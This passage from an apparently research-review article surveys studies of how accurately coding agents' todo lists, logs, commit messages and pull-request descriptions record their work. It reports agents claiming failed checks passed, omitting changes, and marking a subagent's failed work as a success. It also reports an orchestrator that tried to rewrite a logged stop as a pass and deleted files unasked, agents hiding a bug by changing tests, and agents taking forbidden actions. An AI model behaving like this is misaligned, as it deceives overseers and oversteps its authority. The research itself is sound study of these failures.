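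Agents misused other records too. In one session, an agent that was supposed to coordinate others noticed that a subagent had failed, did the work itself and marked the task as a success. Some agents wrote in execution logs that only independent agents were supposed to edit. Such entries can describe the code correctly and still mislead readers, who will assume that a second agent did or checked the work.

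Transluce found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because the judge has to read the entire transcript to know what is missing. Like Transluce, Yang and colleagues assessed the claims that agents made. Neither study measured how much of the work agents reported, so a report could pass as faithful in both even if it never mentioned a server the agent had left running.

### Failed checks in unattended runs

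In benchmarks, there is no user to notice a false claim or complain about it. For *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had 14 agent systems build web and Android applications from design files without supervision, then audited the records of the runs. Verification was incomplete in 27.2% of the runs, and in 8.3% the agent claimed that a failed check had passed.

One agent building a job board wrote a script to test the login and several pages, and set it to stop at the first error. The script stopped because the download program wget wasn't available, but the agent reported in its closing message that the login and page checks had succeeded.

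The 8.3% figure is narrower than the others because it counts only cases where a check visibly failed. It excludes agents that claimed success without running any check. But the instructions for the web tasks may have encouraged false claims. Agents were told that no user was available, that a working application was the only valid way to finish, and that ending with a question counted as failure. An agent in ordinary use can more easily stop and say that it couldn't test the login.

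Guo and colleagues told agents to compare each page with the design before moving on, but found no such check in 73.0% of runs. In a related experiment, two models used the prescribed web framework in 88.3% of runs. Agents may also skip instructions to keep a todo list current. Updating the list is more like comparing pages than using a framework, since the finished application looks the same whether or not the agent does it.

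### How far these rates apply to todo lists

None of these percentages can serve as an error rate for ticked items. The table shows what each would measure if researchers applied the same method to todo lists.

| Study | What the rate counts | Rate | Equivalent for todo lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes with an objection that involved a misreport | 22.58% | Complaints about false statuses, as a share of all complaints |
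| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.24% | Final lists with at least one false tick |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Sessions with at least one misleading claim | 34.7% | Sessions in which any version of the list had a misleading tick |
| Guo and colleagues | Runs with a failed check that the agent reported as passed | 8.3% | Runs in which the agent ticked an item after its check had failed |

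List length strongly affects the second and third rows. If each tick had a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, 40% of ten-item lists would contain at least one false tick. Lists could then look about as unreliable as the reports in Yang and colleagues' sample, even though 95% of their ticks were right.

Researchers should be able to measure the accuracy of todo lists directly with existing data. SWE-chat records the agents' tool calls, which in Claude Code include updates to the todo list. Researchers could sample ticked items and check each one against the log, as Yang and colleagues did with claims in reports. They could also compare items that the agent ticked one at a time with those it ticked in a batch.

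#### Why lists might be more accurate

An agent usually claims less by ticking a todo item than by writing a report. A tick beside "Write the middleware" is accurate if the code exists, and a list of short tasks has little room for the faulty explanations that made up 12.4% of the disputed claims. An agent that ticks an item straight away still has the relevant output in its recent context, but compaction may have removed that output by the time it writes a final report. An agent that leaves all the ticks until the end loses this advantage.

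Breaking a job into items could also expose unfinished parts, but only those the agent knows about. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent updated one form and reported, "All changes are in place", but the same page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. A list with an item for each control would have shown the gap. But an agent that has overlooked those controls won't list them, so it can tick every item and still make the same mistake.

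#### Why they might be less accurate

The status of a todo item such as "fix plugin startup" can't include a qualification, such as what remains to be checked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but the real program still hung. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the test result and said that startup in the real program still had to be checked.

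The agent would have to choose between "in progress" and "completed", and the common rule of keeping only one item in progress could lead it to choose wrongly. To start the next task, it has to either mark the current item completed or move it back to pending, which makes it look as though no work has been done.

Under Transluce's rubric, an overstatement is acceptable if the agent admits the specific gap anywhere in the same message. An agent can therefore write "done" on one line and "I couldn't test this in the browser" on the next, and the report counts as honest. Someone who sees only the ticked list would miss the admission.

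The agent can work around this by splitting the item, for example by ticking "plugin starts with a mock client" and leaving "plugin starts in the real program" pending. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that progress records store established outcomes with their evidence and list the remaining checks separately. They haven't tested whether this helps the people and agents who read the records.

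## What comparisons with the changed files found

Session logs show which commands an agent ran, but a colleague who takes over a project often has only the files and whatever the agent wrote about them. Researchers can test the coverage of the agent's record by checking whether it mentions each changed file, and its correctness by checking each of its statements against the diff.

One 2026 study compared files with a task list while agents were still working through it. Other researchers have compared diffs with pull-request descriptions and commit messages, which are closer to a final report than to a todo list.

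### A file check after every block of tasks

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) analysed nine pieces of work, which they call features, from seven of their own projects. They carried out all nine with Claude Code in September and October 2026. Four were software, including a Fortran solver and a video-analysis program. The other five were revisions of two technical books, two stages of research for an article, and the paper about the study.

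Before the work starts, the agent writes a task file that has a checkbox for each task and lists the files each task may change. The user then approves it. Because the task file is an ordinary file, it doesn't depend on the task tools that Anthropic has turned off by default for newer models. The main agent, or orchestrator, gives each task to a new subagent, the executor, which receives only that task and its list of files. The orchestrator also keeps an execution log.

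The task file groups tasks into blocks, and after each block the orchestrator checks the folder that holds the finished work:

1. At the start of a round (each start or resumption of the work begins a new one), it records the path, size and modification time of every file in the folder.
2. After a block of tasks, it takes a new inventory.
3. It compares the two inventories to find every file that has appeared, changed or disappeared.
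4. It looks for each of those files among the ones that the tasks executed so far in the round had declared.
5. If a file isn't there, it has to record the change and stop the round. It must not undo the change itself.

If the tasks in the rate-limit example declare the middleware, routes, config and test files, the check would flag the logging helper, which the agent edited but never mentioned.

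The comparison finds changes that no task declared, but not declared files that the agent left unchanged. If the agent ticks "add tests" without writing any, there is no change to flag and the block passes. To catch this, the workflow relies on a test written into each task, such as compiling the book after editing a chapter. Abdo and Brom don't report an independent check of the ticks, so their study provides evidence about undeclared file changes but little about false completions.

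### Eleven flagged checks

The task files listed 581 tasks, of which 288 were ticked when the study ended. Five features were complete. Nearly all of the unticked tasks belonged to the two book revisions, which had 63 of 354 tasks ticked.

The orchestrator logged 247 block checks and flagged 11 of them.

| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A program that synchronised the folder with cloud storage | 6 | The check stopped the work in three cases. In two others the work stopped because a task had failed its own test, and in one the orchestrator deleted the files without asking |
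| The orchestrator, working outside any task | 3 | It recorded a reason and continued twice, and logged a stop but continued once |
| A command that tested a task's result | 1 | The work continued |
| The executor | 1 | The check stopped the work |

The executor therefore left only one undeclared change in the folder. It had run a syntax check on its own initiative, which created cache files. The orchestrator stopped, and Abdo and Brom approved deleting the cache files.

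That is a good result for 288 tasks, but every executor received a list of permitted files, and the study included no runs without the list or without the check. The executors might have kept to the same files without either.

The orchestrator followed its own rules less closely. The rules required it to stop for all 11 undeclared changes, but the check stopped the work for only four. In one book project, the orchestrator had replaced some figures without approval, and Abdo and Brom ordered it to restore the originals. The check flagged the reversal, and the orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change that entry to a pass, which would have made it look as if the check had found nothing wrong. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued. The orchestrator checked the next block four minutes later, in the same round, with no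 message from either researcher in between.

In another case, two parts of the record disagreed about a correction that the orchestrator made, outside any task, to an evidence file. The entry for the block check described the correction as authorised, but the entry in the list of deviations didn't mention a request.

### Changes that the log recorded as clean

The figure of 11 counts only checks whose verdict didn't begin with "yes". When Abdo and Brom read all 247, they found more undeclared changes in checks recorded as "yes". For example, the orchestrator had rerun stages of the video-analysis program outside any task and moved files that a set of tests left behind. Abdo and Brom give no total, because a single coder couldn't settle questions such as whether a change the user had authorised should count as undeclared.

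Updating the baseline inventory can also hide earlier changes, because later comparisons treat them as part of the starting state. On at least three occasions, the orchestrator replaced or amended the inventory after changing files outside any task. Once it had created a file on request, once it had moved files out of the folder, and once it had restored a folder that the synchronising program had sent to the trash. All three actions may have been reasonable.

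The check can also miss a later edit to a file that an earlier task declared, because it compares the folder with its state at the start of the round rather than at the previous block. Suppose the first task declares the routes file and the fourth declares only the test file. If the agent edits the routes file again during the fourth task, the check accepts the change because the first task had declared that file. Similarly, in a book project, the researchers edited a chapter online while a task that had declared the same chapter was running, and the check did not attribute any of the changes to them.

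### Picking up interrupted work

The execution logs include information that a todo list can't hold. They contain 154 entries for departures from the plan, about one for every two ticked tasks, and 430 for problems that an agent noticed but did not fix.

An accurate entry doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In one book, the executor noted during four tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. The orchestrator copied the note into the log each time, and nobody dealt with the problem until Abdo and Brom found it while reading the chapter.

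The records let agents resume long jobs. One book revision ran in eight rounds over fifteen days, and the first video-analysis feature ran in nine rounds over six days. In three projects, a session ran out of context and continued from an automatic summary, and the agent then worked from the checkboxes, the execution log and the planning documents' status fields. This is encouraging evidence for written task lists, but it comes from reading the logs, and Abdo and Brom don't measure how often a resumed session repeated finished work or skipped unfinished work.

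They also found that the log for the other book was out of date. It still read "in execution" although no round was running. A later session included a question about where the work had stopped but didn't close the round.

### An agent that judges its own log

The main weakness of this evidence is that the orchestrator ran the checks, recorded the results and decided what to do about them. The projects saved 38 inventories from whole rounds but none from individual blocks, so nobody can recompute the 247 checks. The Git histories of the two book projects would allow an independent check of each round, but Abdo and Brom didn't do one.

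Agents aren't especially good at auditing their own changes. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) looked for unneeded code in agents' patches by reverting each piece in turn and rerunning the tests. Agents asked to find the unneeded code in their own diffs found 36% of it, and 66% of what they flagged was unneeded. Judging whether code is necessary is harder than checking whether a file is on a list, so the orchestrator may have done better. Most of its lapses, though, came after it had seen the change and decided to continue, not from failing to spot a file.

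A second agent may help find undeclared changes. A read-only reviewer subagent examined the execution logs of three features, and all three of its most serious findings there concerned such changes. The study doesn't establish whether these were among the 11.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and studied their own projects. Claude Code wrote the logs and also did much of the analysis, with no second human coder. Separate agent sessions reviewed the paper and found claims the data didn't support, which the final version corrects. For a future version of the workflow, Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software run the check, compare the files' contents and enforce the stop, but they haven't tested this.

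### Pull-request descriptions

The studies of pull requests are much larger and less detailed. Those below all use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents: Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Because the studies share this source, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between studies of separate data. The pull requests date from December 2024 to August 2025, and Codex made most of them.

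Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matched the changes:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file part checks whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, changed. The last part checks whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

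By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were seriously mismatched. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor, 0.9% for Claude Code, 0.8% for Codex and 0.4% for Devin. The Claude Code figure comes from only two mismatches in 220 pull requests.

The true rate is probably higher. Two of the researchers read 600 of the pull requests to test the score. The published precision and recall are consistent with the score having flagged 23 of 42 misaligned descriptions (55%) and wrongly flagged 8 others. If it also flagged 55% of the misaligned descriptions in the full set, the overall rate would be about 2.4%. If the descriptions it did not flag were misaligned as often in the full set as in the 600 (19 of about 569), the rate would be about 4.6%. Low scores were more common in the 600 than in the full set, so the first estimate is probably too low and the second too high.

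Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37.24% of reports, far above even the 4.6% from Gong and colleagues, but the two studies used very different standards. Gong and colleagues looked for descriptions that were wrong as a whole and counted partly accurate ones as aligned. A description that gives the rate limit as 100 requests a minute when the code sets it to 60 can still match the code change in file types, length and task type.

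#### Claimed changes and missing ones

Two people classified the problems in 432 descriptions that were misaligned or only partly aligned. The most common problem, found in 45.4% of them, was claiming a change that isn't in the diff, which Gong and colleagues call a phantom change. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or generic text.

This ranking depends heavily on Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 seriously mismatched descriptions. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's cases. Cursor, Devin and Codex most often understated the scope of their work, in 52.8%, 41.0% and 41.9% of their cases respectively. The method may also overrepresent phantom changes, because the score that helped select descriptions for classification gives the most weight to files that a description mentions but the agent didn't change.

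Some of Copilot's phantom changes may be descriptions of planned work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Such a description was true when the agent posted it, but it becomes misleading if the agent never does the work or never updates the text. The same can happen with a todo item that an agent writes before starting.

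Projects accepted 28.3% of pull requests whose descriptions seriously mismatched the changed files, compared with 80.0% of the others. They accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's seriously mismatched pull requests. An empty or unfinished pull request would probably have been rejected even with an accurate description, so the gap doesn't show how much the inaccurate descriptions hurt acceptance.

### High similarity scores

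Two other studies of the same collection reported more favourable results because they measured similarity rather than errors. Both used embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with related content have similar numbers.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. Similarity scores, where 1 is the highest, averaged 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people with one scoring model, and 0.825 and 0.782 with another.

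With the first model, though, the lowest score for any agent's pull request was 0.72. A measure that gives almost everything a high score can't separate accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones. Scoring each description against an unrelated diff would show how much of the 0.936 comes from agreement about the changes and how much from both texts being about programming. Ogenrwot and Businge don't report such a test. They also left out unmerged pull requests, where Gong and colleagues found most of the mismatches. When Gong and colleagues tried their own embedding model, it flagged 60% of all descriptions as mismatched, but only 8% of those it flagged in the test sample were actually mismatched.

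In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) evaluated commit messages and pull-request descriptions separately. For commits, they had a model write a message from each patch and measured its similarity to the real one. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. For pull requests, they compared the description with the commit messages, and agents scored slightly lower than people (0.86 versus 0.88). Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single commits well but are worse at summarising several together.

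If that also holds for longer records, a progress file with an entry added after each step should be more accurate than a summary written at the end. But the second comparison is between two texts the agent wrote, so an agent that writes "all tests pass" in both the commit message and the description gets a high score whether or not the tests passed.

Commit messages written by people are a modest standard for comparison. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for detecting commit messages that don't match the code, cites earlier research that found about 44% of messages in five open-source projects lacked sufficient detail.

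### Changes that commit messages leave out

The clearest measure of coverage comes from research on refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) used a program to detect refactorings by comparing the structure of Java code before and after each commit. It found at least one refactoring in 5,789 of 14,998 commits by agents. Of those 5,789 commits, 3,907 (67%) had a message containing a word or phrase associated with refactoring.

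The other 1,882 commits contained 18,801 refactorings, or 36.6% of the total. Horikawa and colleagues think agents often tidy nearby code while adding a feature or fixing a bug, then mention only the feature or the bug in the commit message.

The 67% is probably too high. The list of 87 phrases includes any word beginning with "add", "fix" or "chang", so the commit message "Fix login bug" would count as describing a refactoring. One matching word also counts for every refactoring in the commit, however many there are.

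Leaving out a renamed variable inside one function does little harm, but renaming a function that other programs call can break them, and their maintainers may look for an explanation in the commit history. A todo list would probably omit such changes even more often than commit messages do, since the agent writes most items before it knows what it will tidy.

### Changelogs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the entries in agent-written changelogs with the changes they describe. The nearest evidence is on whether agents update documentation at all. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests that changed code and found that 63.2% changed no documentation file. The share ranged from 48.1% for Claude Code to 72.8% for Devin.

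The study counted a change to a changelog, a README or any other text file as a documentation change, so fewer than 36.8% of these pull requests can have updated a changelog. A missing entry isn't always an omission, because some projects have no changelog, others write the entries when they release a new version, and many small fixes don't need an entry. The study didn't compare agents with people, and it didn't check whether an update was correct or related to the code.

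Gaps in documentation also tended to last. When an agent changed a code file without changing any documentation, a later pull request changed that file along with some documentation within 90 days in 24.0% of cases, compared with 48.2% when the original change had included documentation. A changelog that omits a change at first is therefore less likely to be updated later, although some projects document more than others. Among projects with both kinds of change, the difference was smaller, at about 19 percentage points.

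### Changes outside the diff

A diff is good evidence of whether an entry is correct when the entry names something that should be in the files. For example, a reviewer can check "put the limit in the config" by looking for one setting in one file. A list of changed files is weaker evidence. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported "7 locations updated", including a chart button that was supposed to have a new tooltip. The agent had changed the button's file, so a list of changed files would have supported the claim. The diff showed that the agent had only imported the tooltip component and added some text for it, without attaching it to the button.

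Checking an entry that says work was merged or deployed requires evidence beyond the changed files. One agent pushed a fix and said it was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. The diff on the branch was correct, but the merged code didn't contain the fix. In another case, an agent called a service "deployed and healthy", but later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started, which a comparison of source files could not have shown.

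Coverage is harder to test with a diff, because it requires a full list of what the agent changed. In the rate-limit example, the diff left out the installed package, the new database table and the running server, so the list's coverage was 80% against the diff but only 50% against everything the agent did. Even when a diff contains a trace of these changes, such as a new line in a dependency file or the instructions for creating a table, it doesn't show whether anyone installed the package or ran the instructions.

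The inventories that Abdo and Brom studied had the same gap on a smaller scale. They covered only one folder, although they included files there that Git would normally ignore, such as the executor's caches. Executors also wrote scratch files, caches and downloads elsewhere. The only evidence of these is in the executors' own reports, so any they didn't mention would be missing from the study's data.

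The same before-and-after method could also cover installed packages, database tables and running processes. A program could list them when a session starts and again when it ends, then check whether the agent's record mentions each difference. This would be easiest for an agent working alone in a fresh virtual machine, where no synchronising program or colleague changes anything during the session. None of these studies did this, so their results don't show how often agents' records mention changes that a diff can't show.

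## What happens when a later session reads an outdated record

A wrong entry can do more harm after a compaction or in a new session, when it may be all the agent has. Suppose the service in the rate-limit example has two files of API routes. An error could then spread like this:

1. The first session adds the limit to one file, overlooks the other and ticks "apply it to the API routes".
2. The session ends, and the search results that listed both files don't carry over.
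3. A new session starts by reading the progress file, as in Anthropic's harness, and finds the routes marked done.
4. It moves on to the next open item, the documentation, without opening the routes.
5. It writes that every route has a limit, then adds "documented the limit on all routes" to the progress file.

A third session would find two entries and a page of documentation that agree, but all three depend on the first session's tick.

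A later session can also skip work, as the Anthropic sessions did when they declared a job done early. An undercount in STATE.md could have led to the same mistake.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes errors spreading in a similar way between agents working on the same job. In 95 failed runs, the error commonly began as a mistaken belief about the state of the task, which one agent sent to another before an agent acted on it.

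### A resumed attempt that changed nothing

Jarmak retells a case from a February 2026 post in the newsletter Push to Prod. An agent resumed a task and found a task list with most steps ticked and a clean worktree (a working copy of the project with no uncommitted edits). The earlier attempt had changed nothing. The new agent ticked the remaining steps and declared the task complete, also without changing anything.

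A clean worktree could mean that the earlier attempt had committed all its work or that it had done none. The ticked items probably made the first explanation seem more likely. Jarmak calls the account anecdotal, so it is evidence that this failure can happen, but not of how often it does.

Jarmak's remedy is to give each attempt its own identity and a record of its task, branch, starting revision, commands, test results and final revision. An attempt that changed nothing has to record that too. Before trusting the list, the next agent should:

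1. read the actual branch and compare it with the recorded starting revision
2. check which of the expected files and other artifacts exist
3. rerun the tests or other evidence that the next decision depends on
4. decide whether to continue, redo a step or resolve a mismatch first.

In the Push to Prod case, the first step would have been enough to expose the error, because the branch was still at its starting revision and had no commits to support the ticked items. In the rate-limit example, the branch would contain changes to one routes file, so only a test of a route in the other file would expose the error.

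An exercise in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) tests a handoff file by giving a new session only HANDOFF.md and asking it to state what is done and what evidence supports that. The exercise would reveal gaps in the file, but a session could pass by repeating a false claim from it.

### Instruction files that no longer match the code

Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Xu and Wu (2026), reported in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, in which agents mostly followed an outdated file even though the code contradicted it. The experiment used instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which contain directions for agents working on a project.

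The researchers built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another, such as `print()` in the file and logging in every module. Each project came with a request for a new feature that required four or five choices between following the file and following the code. There were 16 kinds of choice, and for each kind, some projects swapped the two conventions so that a model's own preferences wouldn't favour either the file or the code.

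Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it. That made 320 runs.

In the 160 runs without the sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but usually followed the file. Codex CLI pointed it out in only 2 of 80. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

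The extra sentence told agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. With it, 91.4% of choices followed the code, neither agent rewrote existing modules, and the tests passed in every run.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The results fit this explanation, but Xu and Wu didn't vary how the file reached the model.

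#### How far the result applies to progress files

The 90.1% figure does not measure how often agents believe false progress notes. An agent that opens a progress file with a file-reading tool receives the notes as tool output, just as it receives the code. If Xu and Wu's explanation is right, it should then trust the notes no more than the code, unless the prompt tells it to rely on them.

The content also differs. "Use `print()`" says how to write new code, and a developer might want that even if the old code uses logging, so the agents had no clear way to know that the file, not the code, was outdated. "Tests written" describes past work, so a missing test file shows that it is false.

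The finding most likely to carry over is that models can notice a conflict without acting on it. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios for personal assistants, also found that models that recognised an outdated memory didn't always apply the update.

### Do agents check what they inherit?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have falsely marked a task as done in a coding agent's todo list or progress file and measured what the agent did in the next session. The closest experiments use stored memories and instruction files. An agent given an inaccurate record could follow it, check and correct it, or repeat finished work that the record omits.

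#### Following the record

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed a single record in a coding agent's memory and kept everything else the same. The records covered the environment, the repository and the user's settings, such as whether a branch is protected, which determines whether the agent may overwrite that branch's history. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and attempted 150 cases in each condition.

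| Record in memory | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Removing the wrong record produced only 10 more correct outcomes. Agents with no record still often failed the task, so most of the loss in correctness came from lacking the right information. But removing the wrong record reduced the number of runs with an unsafe action from 64 to 14.

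Peng and colleagues also looked for this pattern in 100 sessions from SWE-chat. They kept 40 candidate cases in which an agent continued to use old information despite evidence against it, and a failure, user correction or unsafe change followed. This doesn't imply a 40% failure rate, because a model did the initial labelling and some cases may come from the same session.

Agents may follow an outdated entry because it looks settled. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six one-line memories about a business and let them open the source records behind two. One memory warned against reusing a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. In the main run, 116 of 150 decisions followed the outdated warning. Models made the decision that the newer record supported in all 32 cases where they chose to open the warning's source record, and in 2 of the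 118 where they did not.

When the memory contained the warning, models asked for its source in 20.1% of cases, compared with 66.9% when Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text. A tick on a todo list might discourage checking in the same way.

Adding the date of the latest source record to each memory didn't materially change which memories the models checked. A one-sentence rule to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action did change this, and it raised the share of up-to-date decisions by 89.3 percentage points in one test. The problem largely disappeared when models could open four of the six records instead of two, and coding agents are seldom limited to two checks.

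A note that accurately describes past sessions can also mislead an agent in the next one. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent repaired outdated tests in ten sessions and saved a note describing the pattern. In later runs where the code was wrong and the test was right, agents with such a note hid the bug by changing the test in all 12 runs, while agents without a note did so in none of 12.

Omissions can also mislead. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), summaries passed between agents lost binding rules about what had to happen before the next step. When the summary was degraded, the next agent took a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Restoring the stop label reduced this to zero, while restoring only the missing prerequisite left it at 73.4%. A todo list that includes "deployment: next" but omits "wait for approval" could cause the same kind of error even if all its entries are true.

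#### Checking and correcting

Agents do better when something in the project keeps them from following the outdated record. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three real lines from instruction files that named paths the project no longer used. They had Claude Code try to fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed, in 732 runs with Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

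These lines are more like progress notes than Xu and Wu's conventions are, because each depends on where something is, which the agent can check. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs when the line gave the command for running tests, and in 55 of 80 when it described how to add a component. They never used it in the 84 runs where the task didn't require the file the line named.

In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent found the right location, usually within a few steps. The agent mentioned the problem in its final response in only 21 runs, and no agent edited an instruction file in any run. The request was only to fix a bug, so the task didn't require correcting the file, but the next session would read the same wrong line.

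When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of 20 final responses. It usually found the folder missing while checking its fix. When the report was vaguer, Sonnet found this out earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it.

Some of the agents' checks ran no tests because the outdated command pointed to a folder that no longer existed. These checks still appeared to succeed because agents had sent the output through another program to shorten it, and the shell reported that program's success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check after the fix ran no tests. An agent required to record its evidence could have accurately listed a command and a successful exit status even though no tests had run.

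A general reminder to check records seems to have limited use. On a separate set of 150 cases with wrong records, Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh relevant information. It did so in 105 cases, but only 42.0% of all 150 outcomes were correct and safe. The agent chose what to inspect, so it could refresh one fact and still rely on another that was wrong.

Correcting the stored record had a more lasting effect. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks, and between tasks they cleared everything except the memory. With the wrong record, the agent completed 1 of the 96 later tasks correctly and safely. When their system could verify and correct the record during the sequence, the agent completed 89.

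#### Repeating finished work

A missing entry causes this error. In the crash described earlier, Jarmak stopped the run after a change to an outside system but before that change was recorded. A simple recovery procedure then sent the request again and reported success. A more careful version left the outcome marked as unresolved and stopped so that someone could find out what had happened.

Redoing finished code can also break it. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had other agents take over. At 61 of those points, the code already passed the benchmark's tests. When the Devstral model took over with only the repository and the original request, it ended 14 of the 61 runs with code that no longer passed. With free-form notes about the earlier work, it did so in only one run.

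### What a session loses without a record

The same study provides the strongest measured evidence for keeping notes. Each successor started with the same files and either no notes, free-form notes, structured notes or the full log of the earlier agent's work. The table shows the median number of agent events (actions and tool results) and the share of tasks solved, with 181 runs per cell.

| Successor | Repository only | Free-form notes | Structured notes | Full log |
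|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% | 53, 51.4% | 55, 50.8% | 41, 52.5% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% | 33, 44.2% | 39, 43.6% | 21, 49.2% |
| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% | 123, 43.6% | 125, 44.8% | 73, 49.2% |

Notes reduced the work by between 20% and 46%. They improved the solved rate significantly only for Devstral, and much of that gain came from leaving finished code alone. In 13 of the 17 extra tasks Devstral solved with free-form notes, the code had already been correct.

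The full log saved the most events, but the median opening prompt was about nine times as long as with notes, and a log of several days' work might not fit in the context window.

Code and Git history show what changed, but often not which tests the last agent ran or why it abandoned an approach. Some of the largest gains from notes came at the 31 points where the earlier agent had seen a test fail and edited the code in response. There, Devstral solved 19.4% of tasks with the repository alone and 38.7% when it also had free-form notes. Gemma did slightly worse with the notes than without them.

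In one task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the run with structured notes succeeded. The notes identified the bug and the relevant test and marked the partial fix as uncertain, details that a ticked todo item would have left out.

KC and Budathoki also saw successors trust the earlier agent's interpretation too much and continue along an unproductive path, even though every successor had instructions to treat the notes as history, "not ground truth", and to verify important claims. KC and Budathoki didn't test the notes without that warning, so its effect is unknown. A model wrote the notes from the event log, and a program filled in some of the structured fields, including the changed files and the latest test result, so an agent's own progress file may be less accurate.

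A small change to this experiment would measure how agents respond to a false record that the work is done. At 110 of the 181 points, the work was unfinished and earlier edits hadn't broken existing behaviour. Researchers could write in the notes at those points that the task was complete and all tests passed, then count how many successors stopped without editing the code, how many ran the tests first, and how many corrected the notes.

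## Designs that tie entries to evidence

In an ordinary todo tool, an agent can mark an item completed without showing any evidence. Several designs from 2026 change that. Some remind the agent to record its work or block it from moving on until it does, others ask it for files or test results, and some have the harness write the record instead of the model.

Evaluations of these designs mostly measure whether agents solve more tasks. None gives the share of entries that were true, so the evidence about accuracy comes mainly from how each design works.

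### Reminders during the work

*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to Claude Code in which the agent writes the records and the harness prompts it to keep them current. The agent keeps one file for its current problem and working theory, and another for events such as edits, test results and decisions. It also records which files depend on each other and which procedures have failed. Fixed rules copy the latest entries into a short brief that the agent can consult.

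The harness reminds the agent to update these records after three edits to other files. It sends at most two of these reminders for the edit count it has stored. After every third test run, it also reminds the agent to record the outcome. In the rate-limit example, the first reminder would arrive after the agent edited the third of the five files. An agent that ran its tests only once would not be reminded to record the result. The harness detects only supported editing tools and some shell commands, so the agent could install the package and start the server without triggering a reminder.

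The harness checks the format and history of the records. For example, it can reject an edit that deletes earlier events, which guards against items disappearing, as they can in TodoWrite. It doesn't interpret test results, so the agent can record a failed run as a pass. The agent has instructions to review unresolved warnings before it finishes, but it can stop with some still open.

#### Results and costs

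Zou and colleagues tested StateHarness with Claude Sonnet 5 on three benchmarks. RefactorBench involves a chain of code reorganisations in one project. They also used five long command-line tasks from Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (LHTB) and 37 series of related bugs from ChainSWE.

In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a manager assigns a piece of work, an executor with a fresh context does it, and an auditor inspects the result with read-only tools. The system advances the task's recorded state only on evidence that the auditor has verified.

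| Measure | Claude Code | LongHorizon-Harness | StateHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: whole chains completed | 29.4% | Not tested | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench: checks on imports, calls and documentation passed | 87.0% | Not tested | 95.4% |
| LHTB: mean reward | 0.427 | 0.525 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: working tests broken | 16 | 47 | 23 |
| ChainSWE: leftover inconsistencies | 60 | 69 | 43 |
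| ChainSWE: average time | 300 s | 2,214 s | 383 s |
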